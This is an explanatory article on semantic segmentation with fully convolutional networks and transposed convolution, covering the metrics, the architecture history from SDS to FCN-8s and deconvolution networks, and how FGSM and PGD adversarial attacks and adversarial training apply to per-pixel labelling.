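# Fully convolutional networks, deconvolution and adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation

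## Semantic segmentation and adversarial perturbations

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning a class label, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks have dominated the task since the mid-2010s. Like networks for other visual tasks, they can produce badly wrong output when someone shifts an image's colour values very slightly in a pattern computed for the purpose, called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers first built these perturbations against image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. An attacker of a segmentation network has to change or control hundreds of thousands of labels with one perturbation. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested networks on street scenes of 1024 × 512 pixels, each with 524,288 labels.

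Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, call attacking a segmentation network a much harder optimization problem than attacking a classifier. Ordinary segmentation networks are still vulnerable. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. Networks with ordinary training went from more than 90% of pixels correct to 0.00%, although no colour value changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Because damaging perturbations are harder to find, a tester must search more thoroughly before a report that a network has withstood attack is credible.

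### Labelling every pixel

An image of height $H$ and width $W$ has $N = HW$ pixels and, with red, green and blue at each, $3N$ colour values. Write $x$ for the list of these values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A segmentation network with parameters $\theta$ turns $x$ into $K$ numbers at each pixel $i$, one for each class. These are the logits $z_{1,i}, \dots, z_{K,i}$, raw scores with no fixed range. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

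$$p_{k,i} = \frac{e^{z_{k,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{j,i}}},$$

and the predicted label is the class with the largest probability.

Training needs a measure of error that varies smoothly with $\theta$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class $y_i$, here averaged over the pixels.

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i,i}$$

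A pixel whose correct class has probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the summed loss, while one whose correct class has probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) turned image classifiers into dense predictors and trained them with a per-pixel loss of this kind. They point out that when the loss is a sum over positions, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions, which matters as much for attacks as for training. The loss has no term linking the labels of neighbouring pixels, but the labels are still coherent because the network computes neighbouring outputs from largely the same part of the image.

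Most experiments on attacks use Pascal VOC, Cityscapes or ADE20K. Pascal VOC contains internet photographs labelled with 20 object classes and a background class. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced Cityscapes in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. It contains street scenes from 50 cities, including 5,000 images with fine pixel labels (2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing), and evaluation uses 19 classes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) describe ADE20K in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*. It covers a far wider range of scenes, with 20,210 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test images, and its standard benchmark has 150 classes.

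The human labels are inexact. ADE20K's annotator relabelled 61 images after six months and matched the earlier labels on 82.4% of pixels. On Cityscapes, where the classes are fewer and fixed in advance, different annotators agreed on 96% of pixels.

### Scoring a segmentation

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of class $i$ that the network labels as class $j$, and let $t_i = \sum_j n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to class $i$. Long and colleagues define the two scores that nearly all later papers report:

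$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Mean intersection over union is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

Suppose an image has 96 pixels of road and 4 of pedestrian, and a network labels every pixel as road. Its pixel accuracy is 96%. For road, the overlap is 96 pixels and the union is 100, so the IoU is 96%. For pedestrian, the overlap is 0 and the union is 4, so the IoU is 0%. The mean over the two classes (mIoU) is therefore 48%.

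Pixel accuracy is also much higher than mIoU in real results. FCN-8s, the most detailed network of Long and colleagues, has a pixel accuracy of 90.3% and an mIoU of 62.7% on Pascal VOC, where about three quarters of the pixels are background. On ADE20K, Zhou and colleagues measured a pixel accuracy of 71.32% and an mIoU of 29.39% for the same design. They attribute the gap to classes like wall and floor, which take up so much of the images that pixel accuracy mostly reflects them.

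An attacker could erase every pedestrian from a street scene and leave pixel accuracy nearly unchanged. Mean IoU would fall, but Cordts and colleagues warn that it favours objects that cover a large area. Benchmarks pool pixel counts over the whole test set before computing IoU, so one nearby car outweighs many distant ones. Halmosi and colleagues therefore also compute mean IoU for each image separately. They find that small objects are often easier to attack, even when large objects in the same scene withstand the attack.

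A prediction that ignores the image can still reach an mIoU of roughly 10% on Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues got this score by predicting the most frequent training label at each pixel position for every image. The ordinarily trained Cityscapes networks that Halmosi and colleagues attacked fell to 0.00%. They can score lower than the fixed prediction because a successful attack pushes each label away from the truth, while the fixed prediction is sometimes right by chance.

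### The perturbation and its budget

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, a list of $3N$ numbers, so that the network receives $x + \delta$. When Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the phenomenon in 2013, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ that would produce a chosen wrong label. Their method was slow; Arnab and colleagues put it at several minutes for a single attack. Most later work fixes the size in advance and asks for the greatest damage within it:

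$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single colour value, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is its upper limit. The budget does not limit how many values change, so the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to $\varepsilon$.

Papers give $\varepsilon$ on two scales. Early papers tend to use the scale from 0 to 255 on which image files store colours, and later ones mostly use a fraction of the full range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both scales, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and $\varepsilon = 8$ for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The MNIST budget is far larger, at 76.5/255 against 8/255. All budgets from here on are fractions of 255.

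Arnab and colleagues tested segmentation networks with eight perturbation budgets, from 0.25/255 to 32/255. They stopped at 32/255 because the perturbation is conspicuous by then, and even 0.25/255 caused errors in every network they tested. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change smaller than 1/255, so saving the image would round a perturbation of 0.25/255 away. A result at that size therefore shows the sensitivity of the network's computation more than a practical threat. The common choice today is 8/255, the budget that produced the collapse to 0.00%.

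### Computing an attack: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a classifier with a single correct label $y$ it computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes as each colour value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to $\theta$ to update the network, whereas FGSM keeps the network fixed and changes the image. It takes the sign of each entry of $\nabla_x L$ and shifts every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation that changes each value by at most $\varepsilon$ could raise the loss more.

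Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score $w^\top x$ to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If the $n$ weights in $w$ have an average magnitude of $m$, the worst perturbation changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit $\varepsilon$ on each input stays fixed. For a linear score that uses all 1,572,864 colour values of a 1024 × 512 image, the worst perturbation of 1/255 per value has the same effect as moving about 6,200 typical values through their entire range. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. In their best-known example, a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, 1/255, caused a network to classify a panda as a gibbon after it had classified the original image correctly.

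The loss of a real network is curved, however, and a gradient taken at $x$ may point the wrong way some distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ clips every colour value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly misleading, since the untargeted attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image. They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

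Those three figures describe the same network. Its accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack, because a stronger attack might succeed where that one failed. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence for small images with one label each, but it does not settle the question for segmentation, where an attack can keep increasing the cross-entropy on pixels that are already misclassified.

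### What the attacker wants and knows

FGSM and PGD as given above are untargeted: any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the label $t$ that the network is to produce, and moves down the loss for that label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two forms of FGSM side by side, and they differ in one sign and one letter:

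$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

The target $t$ is a single class in an attack on a classifier, but in an attack on a segmentation network it is a complete map with a label for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues filled in this map by giving each pixel the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. An attacker with a specific goal would more likely choose a plausible scene, such as the same street without its pedestrians, and would then work mostly on keeping the other labels unchanged.

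Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and its parameters and computes the gradients directly. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the alternatives into query attacks, in which the attacker sends many inputs to the victim network and studies the outputs, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the victim.

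Adversarial perturbations are usually weaker when transferred to another network, so a defence tested only against transferred perturbations can look much better than it is. Under 7-step PGD, the resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy in the white-box case. It kept 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training, close to its 87.3% on clean images.

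### Adversarial training

The resistant network owed its resistance to adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network throughout training and has it learn the correct labels of the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images and FGSM images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, at a budget of about 64/255, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form:

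$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the adversarial examples it produces. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over the training data. The procedure is slow because a 7-step attack adds seven gradient computations to each training update.

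How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate the training images. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD gave resistance to PGD and to the other attacks they tried, if the network was large enough. Small networks trained with PGD predicted a single class for every image.

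### One perturbation, many labels

All of this applies formally to segmentation if $L$ is the average loss over pixels, but the gradient then sums contributions that can conflict. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of pixel $i$'s own loss with respect to the image. One FGSM step is then $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\sum_i g_i)$, and to a first approximation it changes the loss at pixel $i$ by $g_i^\top \delta$. This change can be negative for a single pixel even though the total over all pixels cannot. Suppose that raising a certain colour value raises the loss at one pixel at a rate of 3 and lowers it at another at a rate of 2. The sum is 1, so the attacker raises the value, which moves the second pixel's prediction closer to its correct label. An attacker on a classifier can use all $3N$ colour values to change one label, whereas an attacker on a segmentation network must change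 $N$ labels with the same $3N$ values, most of which influence many pixels at once. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *TsallisPGD* that plain PGD on the average loss often needs hundreds of steps for this task, and that testers who stop early overestimate the network's robustness.

The success of an attack also becomes a matter of degree. An untargeted attack on a classifier either changes the label or does not, whereas an attack on a segmentation may cause 40% of the pixels to be mislabelled, or 99%, or only the few that show a pedestrian. Anyone looking for the smallest sufficient perturbation must therefore first define how much damage is enough. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) treats the attack as minimising the size of the perturbation under a very large number of constraints. Rony and colleagues conclude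 that earlier methods solved this problem inaccurately and so overestimated how large a perturbation an attacker needs. Halmosi and colleagues later used the method with the requirement that 99% of pixel labels be wrong.

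## Fully convolutional networks, 2014 to 2015

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient of a loss with respect to the image. There was no practical way to compute this gradient for the best segmentation systems of early 2014, because each was a chain of separate programs, and some steps kept or discarded whole regions of the image, an operation with no useful derivative. Fully convolutional networks (FCNs) replaced the chain with a single differentiable function from colour values to class scores. Long and colleagues wanted this so that they could train every layer on the final segmentation, but it also let attackers compute the gradient.

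### Patches, superpixels and region proposals

The traditional approach, outlined in *A Taxonomy of Deep Convolutional Neural Nets for Computer Vision* (Srinivas, Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues, 2016), first divides the image into superpixels, small groups of adjacent, similar-looking pixels. It then computes hand-designed features for each group, and a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time, assigns the group a class. In 2013 Clément Farabet and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with ones learned by a convolutional network, but their network had only three convolutional layers and still relied on superpixels for the final segmentation.

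A network can also label pixels one at a time, giving each pixel the class it predicts for the square patch centred on that pixel. Neighbouring patches overlap almost completely, so the network repeats nearly all of its work. Li, Zhao and Wang (2014), in *Highly Efficient Forward and Backward Propagation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, timed this on a small network that reads patches of 133 × 133 pixels. On a graphics processor, the network took 55 seconds to produce outputs for all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image patch by patch, and 35 milliseconds to produce the same outputs when they processed the whole image at once.

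They also derived that, for an image of side $s$ and a layer whose input from each patch has side $m$, the whole-image computation should be faster by a factor of about $s^2m^2/(s+m)^2$. With $s = 256$ and $m = 133$, the formula gives about 7,700 for the first layer, and they measured 7,477. The speedup for the whole network was lower, at 1,561, because later layers work on smaller maps.

The most accurate systems classified candidate regions instead of patches. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which was mainly an object detector. A program first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN then stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels, computes its features with a convolutional network and scores them with SVMs. Proposing regions and computing features alone took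 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor. A version for segmentation, which used a different proposal program, reached an mIoU of 47.9% on the Pascal VOC 2011 test set, barely above the 47.6% of the best system with hand-designed features.

Girshick and colleagues had considered sliding their network across the image instead. They decided against it because the units in its upper layers had receptive fields of 195 × 195 pixels and a stride of 32, which made precise localisation "an open technical challenge".

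*Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues, 2014) extended R-CNN into SDS, the system that held the record when the FCN appeared. SDS starts from 2,000 candidate regions per image. One branch of a network computes features from each region's bounding box, and the other from the same box with the background blanked out. An SVM then scores each region for each class, and non-maximum suppression discards every region that overlaps a higher-scoring one. For each surviving region, a set of small classifiers predicts a coarse 10 × 10 mask of the object, and another classifier uses the mask to decide which superpixels belong to the object. A final step pastes the refined regions into a label map.

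SDS scored 52.6% on the VOC 2011 test and 51.6% on the 2012 test, and took about 50 seconds per image. Hariharan and colleagues trained the two branches of the network together, but they trained the SVM and the mask classifiers separately afterwards, so they could not use errors in the final label map to directly correct the features that caused them. Neither R-CNN nor SDS allowed end-to-end training, in which the error in the final output is used to adjust every parameter of the system.

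### Turning a classifier into an FCN

Every layer of an FCN computes each of its outputs from a small square of the layer below and applies the same rule at every position. Let $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ be the list of features at position $(i,j)$ in one layer and $\mathbf{y}_{ij}$ the list in the next. Long and colleagues write such a layer as

$$\mathbf{y}_{ij} = f_{ks}\big(\{\mathbf{x}_{si+\delta i,\; sj+\delta j}\}_{0 \le \delta i,\, \delta j < k}\big),$$

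where $k$ is the kernel size (the width of the square) and $s$ is the layer's stride. The function $f_{ks}$ is a matrix multiplication for a convolution, a maximum for max pooling, and a function of each number separately for an activation layer. Nothing in the formula depends on the size of the image, so a larger image simply produces a larger map of outputs.

Image classifiers end with fully connected layers, which can be rewritten as convolutions so that the network also accepts larger images. VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and reduces them to a 7 × 7 grid with 512 features at each position. Its first fully connected layer computes 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 25,088 values in the grid. A convolution with a 7 × 7 kernel computes the same kind of sum when the kernel fits in only one position, so Long and colleagues rearranged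 the layer's weights into 4,096 kernels. On a larger image, these kernels fit in many positions and produce a map in which each cell is equivalent to the classifier's output on one patch of the image. The next fully connected layer becomes a convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel, which multiplies the features at each position by the same matrix.

This conversion, which they call convolutionalisation, needs no new training. To build a segmentation network, they replaced the classifier's last layer, which scored the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, with a 1 × 1 convolution. It has 21 outputs, one for each of the 20 Pascal VOC object classes and one for the background. The network then produces a coarse map of class scores with a stride of 32, so a 500 × 500 pixel image gets roughly 16 × 16 sets of scores. A transposed convolution, the learnable upsampling layer of these networks,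 enlarges the map to the size of the image. In this first version, they fixed its weights to interpolate smoothly between neighbouring scores.

They trained the network with a cross-entropy loss at every pixel except those the annotators had marked as ambiguous. They started from the classifier's ImageNet weights, because Pascal VOC 2011 has only 1,112 labelled training images for segmentation, and then trained all the layers. This gave an mIoU of 59.4%, compared with 45.4% when they trained only the last layer.

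Long and colleagues converted three classifiers into fully convolutional networks and compared them on the VOC 2011 validation images. FCN-VGG16 reached an mIoU of 56.0%, FCN-GoogLeNet 42.5% and FCN-AlexNet 39.8%. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate as classifiers, so classification accuracy was a poor guide to segmentation accuracy. FCN-VGG16 already scored above the 52.6% of SDS, but the SDS figure comes from the test set, so the two are not strictly comparable.

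### Stride and receptive field

Two layers of this form, one after the other, are equivalent to a single layer of the same form. If the first has kernel size $k'$ and stride $s'$ and the second has $k$ and $s$, then

$$f_{ks} \circ g_{k's'} = (f \circ g)_{k' + (k-1)s',\; ss'}.$$

Each output of the second layer depends on $k$ neighbouring outputs of the first. Their regions of the image start $s'$ pixels apart and are each $k'$ wide, so together they span $k' + (k-1)s'$ pixels. One step of the second layer covers $s$ steps of the first, so the strides multiply. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the receptive field and stride at any depth. VGG-16 has five blocks of 3 × 3 convolutions, each ending in a 2 × 2 pooling layer of stride 2.

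| Part of FCN-VGG16 | Receptive field (pixels) | Stride (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1: two convolutions, pooling | 6 × 6 | 2 |
| Block 2: two convolutions, pooling | 16 × 16 | 4 |
| Block 3: three convolutions, pooling | 44 × 44 | 8 |
| Block 4: three convolutions, pooling | 100 × 100 | 16 |
| Block 5: three convolutions, pooling | 212 × 212 | 32 |
| 7 × 7 convolution (formerly fully connected) | 404 × 404 | 32 |

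The last row matches the 404 pixels that Long and colleagues report. They accepted the stride of 32, which Girshick and colleagues saw as an obstacle, and upsampled to compensate for the lost detail.

The receptive field also determines how many outputs a single input can influence. With fields 404 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart, a colour value away from the border lies inside 12 or 13 fields both horizontally and vertically, so it feeds into about 160 positions of the coarse score map. Each position covers 32 × 32 pixels of the final segmentation. A change at the centre of a 500 × 500 image can therefore affect the scores of most of its pixels.

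In the 2016 journal version of their paper, Long and colleagues tested how much an FCN relies on an object's surroundings by blanking out either the background or the objects in its test images. Its mIoU, excluding the background class, was 84.8% on intact images, 81.0% without the background and 19.8% without the objects, so the network evidently relied mostly on the objects' own pixels. However, a network trained and tested on images with the objects blanked out still scored 37.8%, which shows that an FCN can learn to recognise a good deal from the surroundings. Blanking out the background is a much weaker test than adding a pattern computed to mislead the network, so the drop from 84.8% to 81.0% is no evidence that distant perturbations are harmless.

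### Skip connections

FCN-VGG16 has a stride of 32, so its segmentations have blurred outlines and lack thin structures. Earlier layers have a finer stride, but their receptive fields are too small for recognising objects reliably. Long and colleagues used skip connections to combine predictions from the earlier layers with those from the final layer.

Call the original network FCN-32s, after its stride, and write $S^{32}$ for its coarse map of scores. Let $p_4$ and $p_3$ be the outputs of the fourth and third pooling layers, with strides of 16 and 8. A 1 × 1 convolution, $A_4$ or $A_3$, turns each into class scores of its own, and $U_2$ is a learnable layer that doubles the resolution of a map. The skip connections add the scores together:

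$$S^{16} = U_2(S^{32}) + A_4\,p_4, \qquad S^{8} = U_2(S^{16}) + A_3\,p_3$$

FCN-16s enlarges $S^{16}$ by a factor of 16 to get the final segmentation, and FCN-8s enlarges $S^8$ by a factor of 8. Layers that pad their input can leave the two maps slightly different in size, so the network crops the larger one before adding. The weights of $A_4$ and $A_3$ start at zero, so each new network begins with the predictions of the previous one, and training gradually adds detail from the finer layer.

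The table gives the mIoU of the three networks on 736 images from the VOC 2011 validation set. Long and colleagues chose these images because none appear in the larger training set of 8,498 images used here. In an early version of the paper, the training data mistakenly included some validation images, and they later corrected the scores. The last column gives an approximate upper limit on mIoU for each stride, which they found by shrinking the correct label maps by that factor, enlarging them again and scoring the result.

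| Network | mIoU, conference version | mIoU, journal version | Ceiling for this stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-32s | 59.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% |
| FCN-16s | 62.4% | 65.0% | 92.8% |
| FCN-8s | 62.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

Reducing the stride from 32 to 16 raised the conference version's score by 3.0 points, and reducing it from 16 to 8 added only 0.3. All the scores are far below the ceilings, so most of the remaining error came from recognising the wrong class rather than from coarse output. For the journal version, Long and colleagues updated the parameters after every image instead of every 20, and increased the momentum, so each update carried over more of the previous ones. These changes raised the score of FCN-32s by 4.2 points, more than the 3.3 points that the two skip connections had added in the conference version.

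The finer layers work poorly by themselves. Long and colleagues also trained networks that ended at the fourth and third pooling layers, and these reached an mIoU of only 22.4% and 9.2%, respectively. The skip connections mostly sharpen boundaries, which has little effect on mIoU.

The conference version of FCN-8s scored 62.2% on the VOC 2012 test set, compared with 51.6% for SDS. It took about 175 milliseconds per image, while SDS took about 50 seconds. The journal version scored 67.2% and took about 100 milliseconds per image, though some of the extra speed came from a newer graphics processor.

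### One backward pass for the whole map

Up to a constant factor, the loss of an FCN is a sum of one term per pixel, $L = \sum_i \ell_i$. Long and colleagues apply the resulting sum of gradients to the parameters, which means that training on one whole image is the same as training on all of its overlapping patches as a batch. It holds equally with the image $x$ as the variable:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x \ell_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

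Each $g_i$ is zero outside the part of the image that can influence pixel $i$. Computing half a million gradients separately and then adding them up would be very slow. Backpropagation is faster because it sums the gradients at each layer before passing them back to the previous one.

Backpropagation starts at the logits. For the cross-entropy, the derivative of pixel $i$'s loss with respect to its logit for class $k$ is

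$$r_{k,i} = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_{k,i}} = p_{k,i} - \mathbb{1}[k = y_i],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k = y_i]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These values form a map $r$ with $K$ numbers at each pixel. They are near zero where the network is confident and correct, and largest where it is confident and wrong. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every colour value, the chain rule gives

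$$\nabla_x L = J^\top r.$$

For a 1024 × 512 street scene with 19 classes, $J$ has about 16 trillion entries. Backpropagation carries $r$ back through the network to the image one layer at a time, without ever building $J$. At a convolutional layer with stride 1, this step is a convolution with the kernel rotated by 180 degrees, as Li and colleagues describe. A max pooling layer passes each value back to the position that held the maximum. An FCN's upsampling layers are linear. The gradient also goes back through the skip connections and adds to the gradient from the main path. Where the receptive fields of several pixels overlap, their contributions add up to one number, which the layers below process only once.

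Two sets of timings show how much this saves. AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, takes 1.2 milliseconds to classify a 227 × 227 image in a large batch, and 2.4 milliseconds for the backward pass. Long and colleagues found that, as an FCN, it takes 22 milliseconds to produce a 10 × 10 grid of outputs from a 500 × 500 image, and 37 milliseconds for the backward pass. Processing a hundred patches separately would take 120 milliseconds forward and 240 backward. The saving is only about five- or sixfold because patches with a stride of 32 overlap much less than patches centred on every pixel. With an output at every pixel, Li and colleagues cut the backward pass from 87 seconds to 91 milliseconds. The parameter gradients from the two methods differed by less than one part in a million in absolute value.

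An attacker can also restrict the attack to certain pixels, such as those of a single pedestrian. If pixel $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the loss, the backward pass returns $\sum_i w_i g_i$, so setting a pixel's weight to zero excludes it. Li and colleagues did the equivalent in training by keeping the errors of 128, 512 or 1,024 randomly chosen pixels and setting the rest to zero. The backward pass took as long as it did with all 65,536. Each step of an attack on one pedestrian therefore takes as long as a step of an attack on the whole street. A targeted attack takes no longer per step either, since only the labels in the formula for $r$ and the sign of the step change.

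The backward pass returns only the weighted sum of the pixels' gradients, however, so where they conflict the attacker sees only the net effect. Separating two pixels' gradients takes extra backward passes, and doing this for every pixel would lose most of the computational saving. This is why later attacks on segmentation mostly adjust the weights $w_i$ or the form of the loss, which changes the sum with almost no extra computation.

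### Attacking a pipeline

Even an attacker with full knowledge of SDS would have no gradient from the final label map back to the image. Non-maximum suppression either keeps a region or discards it. A very small change to the image usually leaves that decision unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Where the decision flips, the output jumps and has no derivative. The same is true of grouping pixels into candidate regions and superpixels. Max pooling also makes a selection, but it outputs the selected value, which changes smoothly with the image, so backpropagation can continue through it.

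The attacker could hold the candidate regions fixed, differentiate through SDS's neural network, and lower the score of a particular region. However, the perturbation would be optimized for those regions, and the proposal program might not produce them again from the perturbed image. Otherwise, the attacker is limited to query and transfer attacks.

Speed would be another obstacle. SDS takes 50 seconds per image, so running it 20 times would alone take nearly 17 minutes. Running FCN-8s 20 times takes 3.5 seconds, and a complete 20-step PGD attack on it would take under 10 seconds if the ratio of backward-pass time to forward-pass time is the same as AlexNet's.

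The older systems did not necessarily give more stable labels. In SDS, a perturbation that changed the ranking of two overlapping regions could make non-maximum suppression discard the correct one, changing the label of a whole object. Such perturbations were harder to find without a gradient, but they were not necessarily rare.

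## Deconvolution and the recovery of resolution

Even with its skip connections, FCN-8s has to enlarge its last score map by a factor of 8. It does this with a transposed convolution layer, which Long et al. and many other early papers call deconvolution. This layer limits how much detail a segmentation can show. It also affects what an attacker can achieve, because every gradient passes back through it on the way to the image.

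### Transposed convolution

A convolution is a linear operation, so it is equivalent to multiplication by a matrix. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the example of a 3 × 3 kernel that slides over a 4 × 4 input and produces a 2 × 2 output. If the input is written as a list of 16 numbers and the output as a list of 4, the matrix $C$ has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the nine kernel weights in the positions the kernel covers and zeros everywhere else. The transposed convolution is multiplication by the transpose $C^\top$, which has 16 rows and 4 columns and so turns 4 numbers into 16. It connects the same pairs of positions with the same weights, but in the opposite direction.

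The arithmetic is easier to follow in one dimension. With the kernel (0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25) and a stride of 2, a convolution turns six values into two:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.75 & 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 & 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes transposed convolution as adding up scaled copies of the kernel, one for each input value. With the inputs 2 and 6 and a stride of 2, the second copy starts two places after the first, and the output has six values.

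| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel × 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Kernel × 6 | | | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Cropping one value at each end leaves 1.5, 3, 5 and 4.5. The middle values, 3 and 5, lie a quarter and three quarters of the way from 2 to 6, as in linear interpolation. The outer values are too low because the layer treats neighbours beyond the edge as zeros. In general, $i$ inputs give $s(i-1) + k - 2p$ outputs, where $k$ is the kernel size, $s$ the stride and $p$ the number of values cropped at each end. In this example, that gives 2 + 4 − 2 = 4.

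The name "deconvolution" is misleading because in mathematics it means undoing a convolution, and a transposed convolution does not do that. Multiplying the six sums in the table by $C$ gives 4.75 and 8.25, not the original 2 and 6. Dumoulin and Visin advise against the name because the layer restores the size of a convolution's input but not its values. No layer could restore them in general, since many different lists of six values give the same two outputs.

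An equivalent method inserts $s-1$ zeros between neighbouring inputs, pads the ends with zeros, and applies an ordinary convolution with stride 1. Real software avoids this method because multiplying by zero wastes time, but the zeros help to explain some of the errors that upsampling introduces.

### The deconvolution network

Long and colleagues pointed out that a stack of transposed convolutions with activation layers between them could learn nonlinear upsampling. Noh, Hong and Han (2015) built a deep network on this idea in *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation*. They considered the FCN's score map, with about 16 × 16 positions, too coarse for simple interpolation to recover an object's outline. They also noted that, because its receptive field had a fixed size, the FCN tended to label objects much larger than the field inconsistently and to miss much smaller ones.

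The first half of their network is VGG-16 without its last layer, and it reduces a 224 × 224 image to a single list of 4,096 features. The second half mirrors the first, expanding the list into a 7 × 7 grid and then doubling the resolution five times to produce 21 class scores at each of the 224 × 224 pixels. The network has about 252 million parameters, compared with 134 million for FCN-VGG16.

An unpooling layer performs each doubling. When a max pooling layer in the first half keeps the largest of four values, it also records that value's position. The matching unpooling layer puts its input at the recorded position and zeros at the other three. Suppose a pooling layer receives 1, 7, 3 and 2 and passes on the 7, which was in the top right corner. If the second half later computes a 5 for that part of the image, unpooling writes the 5 in the top right corner of a 2 × 2 square. Several layers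 of 3 × 3 filters then fill in the sparse map. Noh and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that the recorded positions preserve the structure of the particular object, while the filters supply the typical shape of its class.

Deconvolution accounts for very little of the enlargement in this deconvolution network. The first transposed convolution expands one position into a 7 × 7 map, but all the others have a stride of 1 and leave the map's size unchanged. With that stride, a transposed convolution is an ordinary convolution with the kernel flipped.

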